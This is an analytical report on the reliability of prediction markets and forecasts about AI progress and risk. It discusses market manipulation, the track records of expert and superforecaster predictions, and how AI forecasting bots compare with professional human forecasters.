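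Companies could instead run internal markets for their employees. Cummings, Pennock and Vaughan (2016), in *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets*, note that staff may hesitate to bet against their own team for fear of angering managers, which may help explain why Google's internal markets were too optimistic. Adding randomness can hide each person's bet in a single sealed round of betting. But the researchers prove that, under general conditions, the organiser of a market that trades continuously must either risk unlimited losses or let the privacy protection weaken quickly as trades accumulate. An AI company that wants honest forecasts of its own safety failures would therefore do better with occasional sealed rounds.

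### Making the forecast come true

Some traders can change the event they bet on. In October 2025, Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone on the call would say them. He seems to have done it as a joke, but a speaker with money on the outcome could do the same. People who know the outcome in advance are often the ones who decide it. Political Wire's *Prediction Markets Raise Insider Trading Fears* (2026) quotes CNN on similar markets about what Vice President JD Vance would say at a campaign stop, where "campaign staff and speechwriters are surely in the loop".

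Many AI questions can be manipulated because people can bet on outcomes they can influence. Suppose an engineer pays 20 cents each for 10,000 shares that pay $1 each if a model misses its June release date. A delay would earn the engineer $8,000, and one more round of testing might be enough to cause it. Someone could also influence how a question resolves without changing anything important, for instance by adding votes to the public leaderboard that decides which model is best.

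Large disasters are harder to arrange, and a small market would be a poor way to profit from one. If people have bet only $50,000 on the cyberattack question, an attacker can win at most that much from them, and could make far more by betting against the victims' shares. Outcome manipulation is therefore a greater threat to the short-term questions on which forecasters build their track records than to forecasts of catastrophe.

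### What the platforms know about their users

Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, has to check its customers' identities, and it has used its records against insiders. Gizmodo reports that it banned a former candidate for governor of California and a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast. KGTV's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) reports that in October the exchange was examining a handful of small bets on the person Trump chose.

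Polymarket now runs two exchanges under different rules. In *Polymarket is in a high-stakes race to win back trust*, Sweet (2026) reports that the company reopened in the United States at the end of 2025 through a licensed exchange, which executives describe as walled off from the international one. It has hired former Justice Department and FBI officials to run enforcement and surveillance. Americans have regularly got around the ban on using the international exchange. Sirolly and colleagues found no identity checks there as of January 2026.

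| Platform | What users can win or lose | Identity check | Extra accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | Standing and some prizes | Possibly, when claiming a prize | Forbidden in competitions |
| Manifold | Play money and standing | None for ordinary play-money trading | Against the rules as a way to collect bonuses |
| Polymarket, international | Cryptocurrency | None as of January 2026 | Easy to open, but a wallet can't trade with itself |
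| Polymarket US | Dollars | Yes | Hard to open without another person's identity |
| Kalshi | Dollars | Yes | Hard to open without another person's identity |

Platforms that check identities can be harder for outsiders to monitor. Researchers were able to find the wash-trading clusters and the 13 new wallets because Polymarket's international exchange records every trade on a public blockchain. On Kalshi, only the exchange and its regulator can link trades to a customer, so the official has to trust them to look for suspicious trading. Real-money exchanges could help both regulators and outsiders by checking identities privately and publishing each trader's history under a lasting pseudonym.

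Identity checks don't prevent a verified customer from buying shares to mislead the public. The Intrade trader could already do this with a single account.

### Why AI risk questions are easier to move than elections

A market on AI catastrophe may be easier to manipulate than an election market, which has thousands of traders, daily polls, rival exchanges and a result within months. The AI market may have only a few dozen traders and no polls, and its traders can't be confident that a strange price is wrong. Rasooly and Rozzi left markets that ran beyond 2025 out of their main experiment because such markets are less typical of other platforms, but they accept that very long-run markets may be relatively easy to manipulate.

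Time weakens correction even when traders are sure of themselves. Suppose everyone believes that an event has probability *p*, and a dollar invested elsewhere would safely grow to *R* dollars by the time the question resolves. A trader who plans to hold shares until then has no reason to bet on either side while the price is between

*p*/*R* and 1 − (1 − *p*)/*R*.

With a probability of 5% and interest of 4% a year, a manipulator could leave the price anywhere in these ranges:

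| Question resolves | Lowest price | Highest price |
|---|---|---|
| In one month | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| In four years, at the end of 2030 | 4.3% | 18.8% |
| In 24 years, at the end of 2050 | 2.0% | 62.9% |

Some exchanges pay interest on open bets, which narrows the range, and traders may act sooner if they expect others to correct the price quickly. But the official's cyberattack question could trade at 15% for years even if every trader thought the chance was 5%.

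Moving the price can also be very cheap. On Manifold, an automated dealer sells both kinds of share and raises the price as people buy. If it starts at 50% with *L* shares of each kind, the cost of moving the price from *p* to *p*′ is

*L*(√(*p*′/(1 − *p*′)) − √(*p*/(1 − *p*))).

With 1,000 shares of each kind, moving the price from 5% to 30% costs about 425 units of play money, worth $4.25 at the exchange rate during the experiment. The buyer gets shares in return, so the expected loss is about $2.60 if the true chance is 5%. Holding the price at 30% would cost more, because the buyer would have to offset every bet against it.

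Companies and people with a reason to manipulate forecasts would push them in different directions. A security vendor gains from a high forecast of cyberattack risk, and so might an organisation that raises money to prevent attacks. An AI company facing new regulation would prefer a low one, though it may want a high price on questions about rapid progress. Someone who has bet against an AI company's shares might want headlines about a dangerous model. Polymarket has partnerships with CNBC and CNN, so a distorted price could reach far more people than visit the market.

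A vendor bidding for the official's contract has a reason to manipulate the market price once it learns that she relies on that price. The average price from the months before she announced the decision is therefore a safer guide than today's price, unless real news has come out since.

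## How forecasts about AI have turned out

A market price can also be wrong without manipulation if honest traders are bad at forecasting AI. Enough AI questions have resolved since 2022 for the official to check how well different kinds of forecasters have done. Most of them are questions about what AI systems can do or how much money their makers earn, and very few are about harm.

In most fields, a crowd's probabilities are reliable on average. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved prediction-market contracts on four platforms and found that events happened about as often as prices implied. But *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) warns that pooling subjects can hide large differences in calibration. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that the million-contract study also found systematic errors in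 some highly consequential areas. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly", where techniques that work well elsewhere seem to fail.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. It recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters and gave them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

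The AI results surprised both groups, but they surprised the superforecasters more. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
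| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Across all 38 questions, though, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

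The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about climate technology. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the experts' $3.50. Plants that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts' lead on AI may therefore reflect specialists' optimism about their own fields as much as special knowledge.

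Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which mattered much more than choosing between the two groups. Individual participants in both groups did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Even the medians did not clearly beat the trend rule. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

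### Near-term accuracy and beliefs about extinction

The tournament's most important result for the official is that forecasters' accuracy on the 38 resolved near-term questions had close to zero correlation with their beliefs about each of the long-term risks. On human extinction by 2100, the experts' median was 6% and the superforecasters' was 1%, and the accuracy results give her no reason to lean toward higher or lower estimates.

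A reader will never see extinction forecasts scored, so she has to judge the forecasters by their answers to shorter-term questions. The tournament results don't show that this is a mistake, but they don't help her choose between 6% and 1%.

The study could also have missed a real relationship. With 169 people, chance alone can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction. Luck in the scores also makes true correlations look smaller. Season-to-season figures from the Good Judgment Project suggest that only about a fifth of the variation in scores over 38 questions reflects skill. A true correlation of 0.3 between skill and beliefs about risk would then appear as about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample of this size.

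All the participants forecast the same 38 outcomes, so the results depended partly on how those events happened to turn out, and adding participants would not have changed that. If language models had stalled in 2023, people who expected slow progress would have scored better, and the correlations might have been different. Near-term questions also can't distinguish worried forecasters from unworried ones if both give the same answers. Some of the questions due in 2030 may distinguish them better. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts put the probability at 9%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%.

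### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus published scores for its AI forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions with numerical answers, after an outside analysis had suggested that the forecasts were little better than chance. On the yes-or-no questions, the community median had a Brier score of 0.207 (lower is better), and an aggregate weighted by forecasters' track records scored 0.182. Always answering 50% would score 0.25.

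These scores are much worse than the site's average of about 0.12 to 0.13 across all subjects. Metaculus suspects that AI questions are harder. Its simulation also shows that 64 questions are too few to judge the forecasts with much confidence, because the community would have scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time even if its probabilities had been perfectly calibrated.

Weighting accounts by their track record seemed to help on the yes-or-no questions but not on the numerical ones. On the numerical questions, the record-weighted aggregate had an average error of 0.103, compared with 0.096 for the plain community forecast. A forecaster who treated every answer in the range as equally likely would have scored 0.172. A commenter on the analysis wrote that the community had been overconfident on its worst AI questions, and that extremising its forecasts made this worse.

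Forecasts about AI were also weak in a contest that offered prize money. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 69 resolved questions from the contest, which Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, commissioned in 2019. The combined forecast, which gave more weight to forecasters with better track records, averaged 0.70 on a scale where a know-nothing forecast scores zero and higher is better. The average for numerical questions across Metaculus was 2.17. The combined forecast underestimated progress on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI systems, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. These errors roughly cancelled out, so the forecasts as a whole showed no bias towards fast or slow progress.

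### A crowd that expected fast progress

A group with fewer credentials forecast AI benchmark results more accurately. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a publication about AI, asked its readers and followers to forecast the state of AI at the end of that year, and 421 people took part. According to Epoch AI, a research group that analysed the results, 73% said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. They were also unusually worried, with three quarters giving more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

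| Measure | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
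| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The FrontierMath forecast looks better than it was because some people answered after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 24%. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* notes that this score exceeded the median forecast of everyone who had answered before the announcement, and that later entrants gave much higher numbers. When the field moves this fast, a forecast's date can matter more than its author, so the official should check when each of her five sources last updated.

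The forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculates that this explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8 times. They overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's biggest problem, when about 0.6% did.

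The survey's questions about whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers were closer to the official's subject. The median forecaster gave a 60% chance of a rise in the cybersecurity rating and a 65% chance of a rise in the rating for models' ability to act autonomously, and OpenAI raised both. It also raised its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, a change the median forecaster had given only a 30% chance. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help someone with basic training. However, these ratings are a company's judgments about its own products and don't measure harm that has occurred.

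People who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well on near-term forecasts as people who expected it later. As in the 2022 tournament, near-term accuracy did not show whose broader view of AI progress was right. Epoch AI explains that someone can predict rapid benchmark gains and still expect slow progress overall if they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work.

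### Expert panels and surveys of researchers

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025, panelists predicted how well the best model would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert forecast 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*.

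A reader objected that the score came from only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The previous leaders had each solved one, and three different ones between them. With so few problems, luck could easily move a score by 12 percentage points, so this result is weaker evidence of a five-year error than it first appears.

A later survey produced a similar result on a different test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures how long a software task can be, in skilled-human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. When LEAP asked about this in April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts for the end of the year were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

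By then the superforecasters no longer expected slower progress than the experts. Their median date for reaching eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Since the previous summer they had also raised their estimates of AI's impact on society by about twice as much as the experts had. Criticism of superforecasters for their 2022 forecasts is therefore criticism of views that many of them have since changed.

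The largest recorded misses are in mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026. LEAP's median expert had given a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help solve one, by 2040. A few months before OpenAI published the solution, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance of one in 2026, according to Alexander.

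These researchers may know a great deal about AI without knowing how to forecast it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports on an earlier survey in the same series, says that its participants are not known to have unusual forecasting skill. Their answers also changed substantially with the wording of the questions.

### Company leaders and *AI 2027*

Todd compared forecasts from several groups with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. His rule of thumb is that whatever they predicted would happen within six months took six to 18 months.

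Todd also graded his own forecast. As a member of LEAP, he forecast in August 2025 that the best score on FrontierMath would reach 32% by the end of 2026. Most panellists gave lower figures. The score reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. About eight months before Todd's forecast, the AI Digest's volunteers, who had answered an appeal on social media, forecast 40% for the end of 2025. They did better here than the LEAP panel, which was chosen for its expertise.

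Todd's ranking of company leaders is less reliable than his other comparisons. Panellists give numbers on set questions, but leaders mostly make public remarks, which someone has to select and interpret. Todd also had a stake in the result, because critics had accused him of repeating company hype in a 2025 article.

A different selection of remarks makes the leaders look much worse. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) follows 11 prominent predictions and had settled five by September. Only the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four failures included predictions by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI about what AI would do by the end of 2025 or earlier. The two verdicts are partly compatible, because a prediction that comes true a year late counts as a failure on the ledger but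 a near miss under Todd's rule. A year's delay may matter a lot to the official, who has to decide whether to buy protection now or later.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is easier to grade because its named authors made many dated, numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as they had described. At that rate, changes they expected to take two years would take about three. In July they raised the preliminary figure to about 75%.

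Some of their forecasts were too high and others too low. They expected the best score on SWE-Bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. They expected OpenAI's annualised revenue to reach $18 billion by the end of the year, and it was about $20 billion. Todd notes that in the scenario the largest AI company was earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, while Anthropic was earning about $65 billion by then.

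Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions, and the method they chose affected the result. Averaging over categories of prediction gave a pace of 58% to 66%, while counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They had also published a graph that contained an error. On one measure of coding ability, progress was slightly ahead of their intended model but at only 66% of the pace the faulty graph showed. But they published a spreadsheet of their predictions and how each turned out, as pseudonymous authors could also have done, so a sceptic can grade them again.

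### Does forecasting skill transfer to AI?

None of these studies compared named forecasters with unnamed ones on the same AI questions, so they can't show whether using a legal name improves accuracy. They do show that some well-known marks of quality poorly predicted who would be right about AI. Superforecasters had earned their title mostly on geopolitical questions, and in 2022 they gave the AI outcomes that occurred less than half the probability that the experts did. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, also notes that skill in one domain doesn't necessarily carry over to others.

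A general track record should get less weight when skill transfers poorly to AI questions. The earlier calculation gave an account with 237 resolved questions and a lead of 0.02 Brier points 2.2 times the weight of an average member of its group, assuming that the new question was like the old ones. The correlation between general skill and skill on AI questions might be 0.4, close to the 0.39 that Tetlock found between political experts' calibration inside and outside their specialties. In that case, if skill varies as much on AI questions as on others, only 40% of the account's expected lead carries over, and its weight should fall to about 1.3 times the average. The official should score the pseudonymous account's AI questions separately.

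People who stood to gain from rapid progress forecast capabilities comparatively well. Company leaders may have done so because they had seen unreleased models, which is also a reason to listen to unnamed insiders on technical matters. But company leaders have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress whatever they have seen, and a forecaster who always predicts it will look skilled when progress is fast.

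One way to tell the difference is to check whether someone forecast less progress where progress turned out to be slower. Todd and most other forecasters pass one such test, since they correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on software repair and underestimated it on hacking. The failed predictions in the ledger include one by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. This suggests that leaders may be better at judging what models can do than how quickly employers will use them.

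LEAP could eventually provide better evidence. Murphy and colleagues found that differences between experts account for about half of the variation in its forecasts, so some panellists can be nearly right even when the median is poor. The organisers plan to identify the most accurate panellists and report their views on other topics. Readers could then judge forecasters by their track record on AI questions instead of their job titles or their scores on geopolitical questions.

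### Other explanations for the misses

Forecasters may have made one large mistake rather than several separate ones. MATH, MMLU and QuALITY all test language models, so faster progress than expected would raise all three scores. The probabilities in the tournament's table can be used to estimate how much this matters, if each is read as the chance of progress at least as fast as what occurred. Over many questions, a calibrated group's probabilities should be spread evenly between 0% and 100%. If the four AI questions were independent, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less about once in a thousand times. If the same surprise determined all four results, it would do so about once in ten. The experts' average of 24.6% would be a 1-in-25 event in the first case and a 1-in-4 event in the second.

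The tournament on its own is therefore weak evidence of bias. But forecasters kept underestimating progress even after earlier surprises, so a single unforeseeable shock became a less convincing explanation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a project run by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between 2021 and 2023, in which both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on the MATH benchmark. LEAP's experts were again too low on programming and mathematics in 2025.

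Early scoring can also make good forecasts look too low. Suppose a perfect forecaster gives ten unrelated milestones a 30% chance each of happening by 2030, and one happens in 2026. That forecast is scored and looks like an underestimate, while the other nine stay open and don't count yet. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (Lehmann, 2025) found this effect in 2,018 resolved Metaculus questions. Only 35 of them had deadlines still in the future, but including them raised the apparent frequency of events by about 1.5 percentage points at any given forecast probability.

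Several of the most striking AI misses come from questions whose deadlines have not passed. A forecast of a benchmark score at the end of 2026 can prove too low by September, but nobody can show that it was too high until the year ends, so any list of misses compiled before then is skewed toward forecasts that were too low. That skew can't explain a gap as large as the one between 32% and 94% on FrontierMath. The AI Digest survey avoids the problem because its questions covered a period that had ended, and its benchmark forecasts were mostly close.

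Forecasts can look too slow or too fast depending on which questions and dates are chosen. Prieto mentions a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus that found weak signs of a bias towards expecting progress too soon. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed forecasts of 32 milestones that 352 AI researchers had made about six years earlier, and concluded that they had got the overall pace "just right". Todd says that progress sped up in 2024 and that his early forecasts were too low partly because he expected it to slow down again. The recent evidence therefore comes mostly from one unusually fast period. An official who raised every AI forecast to correct for recent underestimates would overshoot if progress slowed.

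### From capability to harm

A good forecast of what models can do is only part of what the official needs. If an attack causing $100 billion in damage would require a much more capable model, the probability of the attack is the chance that such a model becomes available in time, multiplied by the chance that someone then uses it to cause that much damage.

The pseudonymous account's 4% might combine a 20% chance that such a model appears with a 20% chance of a huge attack if it does. If the model has since appeared, the same reasoning now gives 20%. But the 4% might instead combine an 80% chance of the model with a 5% chance of an attack, in which case the model's appearance raises the forecast only to 5%. The official needs both figures to know how far to correct the account's forecast for surprising AI progress, so she should ask for them.

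Almost all the evidence from scored forecasts concerns the first of these probabilities. For the second, the wording of the question may matter more than who answers it. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* cites an experiment in which college graduates estimated the existential risk from AI. When the researchers showed them examples of very unlikely events, their estimates fell by a factor of nearly a million. The official should make sure that all five sources are answering the same question, with the same definition of damage and deadline.

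Even if the unnamed insider were certain that the necessary model exists, a 50% forecast would imply a one-in-two chance that someone uses it to cause that much damage by the deadline. Neither company leaders nor AI researchers have a record of scored forecasts on questions like that.

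## AI systems as pseudonymous forecasters

The last of the official's five forecasts, 6%, comes from a bot whose account name serves as its pseudonym. Bots can answer hundreds of questions in a few months, so they build long track records much faster than people do. But an operator can replace the AI model behind an account overnight, and dozens of accounts may run on the same model.

### How bots compare with professional forecasters

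Metaculus tests bots in a series of live tournaments called FutureEval, in which a team of the site's paid Pro Forecasters answers a random sample of the bots' questions. *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that Metaculus later scored, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten Pros forecast 99 of them.

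The Pros had three days for each question and could read and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered during the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus ranked the bots on the 198 questions that the Pros hadn't answered and put the top ten in a team, so luck on the shared questions couldn't help a bot get in. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts, and the bot team's score was

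100 × ln(*b*/*h*),

where *b* is the probability that the bot team gave to what happened and *h* is the probability that the Pros gave. If the bots say 60%, the Pros say 70% and the event happens, the bots score about −15. A season average of −20 means that where the Pros gave the actual outcome 70%, the bots typically gave it about 57%. At −1.25, the bots would have given it about 69%.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
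|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | About −6.5 to 6.0 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a *p*-value of 0.935 for the summer gap, which implies the interval in the last row. The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score but less precise, and it is consistent with a real gap of several points in either direction. The large improvement came between mid-2025 and spring 2026.

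In spring, nine of the ten individual Pros still outscored every bot, and in summer four did. This is compatible with a near tie between the teams, probably because the Pros could see one another's forecasts, so each Pro's forecast already contained some of the team's knowledge. The spring results list the humans only as "Pro A" to "Pro J", so readers have to trust Metaculus that they are proven forecasters.

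Bots also enter the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to everyone on the site. According to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, simple bots run by Metaculus finished 37th of 551 in summer 2025, 23rd of 539 that autumn, and 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026. Those rankings make the bots look better than they were, because many people answered only a few questions. Among entrants who answered more than three quarters of the questions, the bots came 37th of 51, 23rd of 42, and 33rd of 54.

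More elaborate bots have done better. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reports that a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 cup. On 20 August, with the summer cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen, but he compares these placings to exhibition results and says they don't prove that bots are as good as human forecasters.

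### The parity dispute

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives entrants sets of 500 questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Software generates half of them from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The rest come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading system, from Cassi AI, was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. A test of whether Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a *p*-value of 0.41, and systems from xAI and Google DeepMind had values between 0.14 and 0.16. The data therefore can't show a difference in accuracy, but they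 don't establish that there is none.

An entry from an unnamed team, listed as "Anomous 8, ensemble", also outranked the superforecasters on market questions. ForecastBench hides such entries unless readers choose to display them. It collected this entry's forecasts before the outcomes were known, so the score is as strong as a named company's would be as evidence of past accuracy. But readers can't tell whether the team also entered many worse systems, and have nobody to ask for a new forecast.

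In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objected that the human scores behind the parity finding came from a single exercise in July 2024. It also objected that the forecasters had worked largely alone and updated very little, although superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts. Hatch's *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, also from Good Judgment, adds that today's models answer completely different questions from the ones the humans answered. ForecastBench therefore has to adjust for the difficulty of each question to compare the models with the humans.

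The Forecasting Research Institute had already acknowledged that the comparison becomes less reliable as the human forecasts age. It said the results were more consistent with parity than with AI superiority, and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

FutureEval is a better answer to Good Judgment because its Pros forecast the same questions at the same time as the bots and could talk to one another. They still led by only a quarter of a point in summer. Good Judgment's article cited Metaculus's Pros as leading bots "by a large margin", which was true of the 2025 results but not the 2026 ones. The Pros may not be as good as Good Judgment's best teams, though, and FutureEval's questions all resolve within months.

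### Whether a bot adds anything to the market price

Good Judgment also objected that an AI system could score well by copying the market. ForecastBench shows entrants a price for each market question, taken ten days before forecasts are due, and the superforecasters saw prices too. An earlier model, GPT-4.5, made forecasts that had a 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw.

In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated the score an entrant would get by submitting the displayed price unchanged. On the benchmark's index, where higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50, copying would score 70.93. In August 2026, the superforecasters scored about 75.6 and Cassi's system about 76.6, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than copying would.

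A stricter test compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. Of these, 442 were significantly worse than the market and, after correcting for the number of tests, none were significantly better. The test puts entrants at a disadvantage because that price was ten days newer, and more accurate, than the one ForecastBench had shown them. An entrant who copied the displayed price exactly would count as worse than the market, so some of the 442 may have been no less accurate than the price they were shown.

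Individually, Cassi's system (*p* = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median (*p* = 0.017) beat the newer price, but luck would be expected to produce about two such results among the roughly 90 entries that weren't clearly worse than the market. Dominus argues that these two deserve separate treatment because other people had singled them out before the analysis. That is convincing for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard all along, but less so for Cassi, which the Forecasting Research Institute had named because it topped the leaderboard.

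ForecastBench also ran its own simple models with and without the displayed market price. They scored 68.1 with it and 51.5 without it, which is barely better than always forecasting 50%. Those models had none of the search tools that the best bots use, so the result doesn't show that a modern bot would do as poorly without the price. Before Dominus wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute had disclosed that seeing prices gives models an advantage, and it publishes a leaderboard for models that don't see them.

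Some anonymous entries are often very close to the market price. "Red-lizard" was within half a percentage point of it on 67% of its forecasts, and "blue-turtle" was that close on 58%. This doesn't prove that they copied the market, because about half of the market questions had prices within five points of 0% or 100%, where any competent forecaster would be close. Readers could tell whether the entries copied if the builders disclosed what information their systems received.

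Dominus appears to be a pseudonym, but the article links to the code and explains how to recompute every number, so a reader can check the analysis without knowing who wrote it.

The official should ask whether the bot looked at a market before it said 6%. If it did, counting both the bot and the market would double-count some information. A bot that follows prices will also repeat any distortion in them, so a security vendor that manipulates a small market could influence what looks like an independent forecast. Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* test on US interest-rate decisions in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market, and explained that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". The operator could run the bot again with all prediction markets blocked and give the official both numbers.

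### When the model changes but the name stays

A bot can change completely between two questions, while a human forecaster changes gradually over years. In the spring FutureEval tournament, Metaculus kept its own bots fixed, but outside operators could switch models or rewrite prompts during the season. The record of the winner, GreeneiBot2, which forecast 288 of the 297 questions, could therefore cover more than one system. The bot's maker has described how it works but hasn't released the code.

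Changing one setting can greatly affect how well a bot forecasts. Metaculus gave two bots the same prompt and the same model, GPT-5.1, but let one do more reasoning before it answered. That bot averaged 11.3 points per question against Metaculus's other bots, while the other averaged 4.6. The version with more reasoning also did better in the seven other pairs that Metaculus ran. An operator who reduced the reasoning to save money after a good season would keep the account's track record, but the bot would forecast less well.

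*AI Forecasting in 2026* warns that even an unchanged model's scores drift downward as its training data goes out of date. On one benchmark it cites, models' performance on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years. Letting a model search for news reduces this loss but doesn't remove it.

Part of a bot's skill, however, comes from its operator's scaffolding, meaning the prompts, search tools and checks around the model. In the autumn 2025 tournament, the five best bots with scaffolding beat a simple bot by 5 to 11 points per question, which equals about nine months of progress in the underlying models. A new version from an operator with a good record therefore deserves more trust than the first bot from an unknown operator.

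Suppose a bot has 237 resolved questions, but its current model answered only the last 40. Under the assumptions used earlier for human accounts, shrinkage would leave about 42% of the observed lead for a record of 40 questions and 81% for a record of 237. The right figure for this bot is somewhere in between, but the official can't estimate it unless the operator reveals when the model changed and how much else changed with it.

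### Many bots, few independent forecasts

One operator can enter several bots, and they may all do well. Preseen's Atlas and Chestnut both made the ten-member bot team in spring, and three entries from a company called Torchcast led ForecastBench's early leaderboard in July. The shared names make those connections obvious, but an operator could give each bot an unrelated name. An operator could also enter fifty bots at almost no cost and advertise only the luckiest.

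Adding bots to a combined forecast often makes it worse. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, compared with −0.26 for the top ten. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51, teams of two to ten scored around −2, and scores fell as teams grew beyond ten. Many of the extra bots were poor forecasters. Poor forecasters can still produce a good median if their errors are unrelated, but the median of all 274 did badly because many bots were wrong in the same direction or too unsure about the same things.

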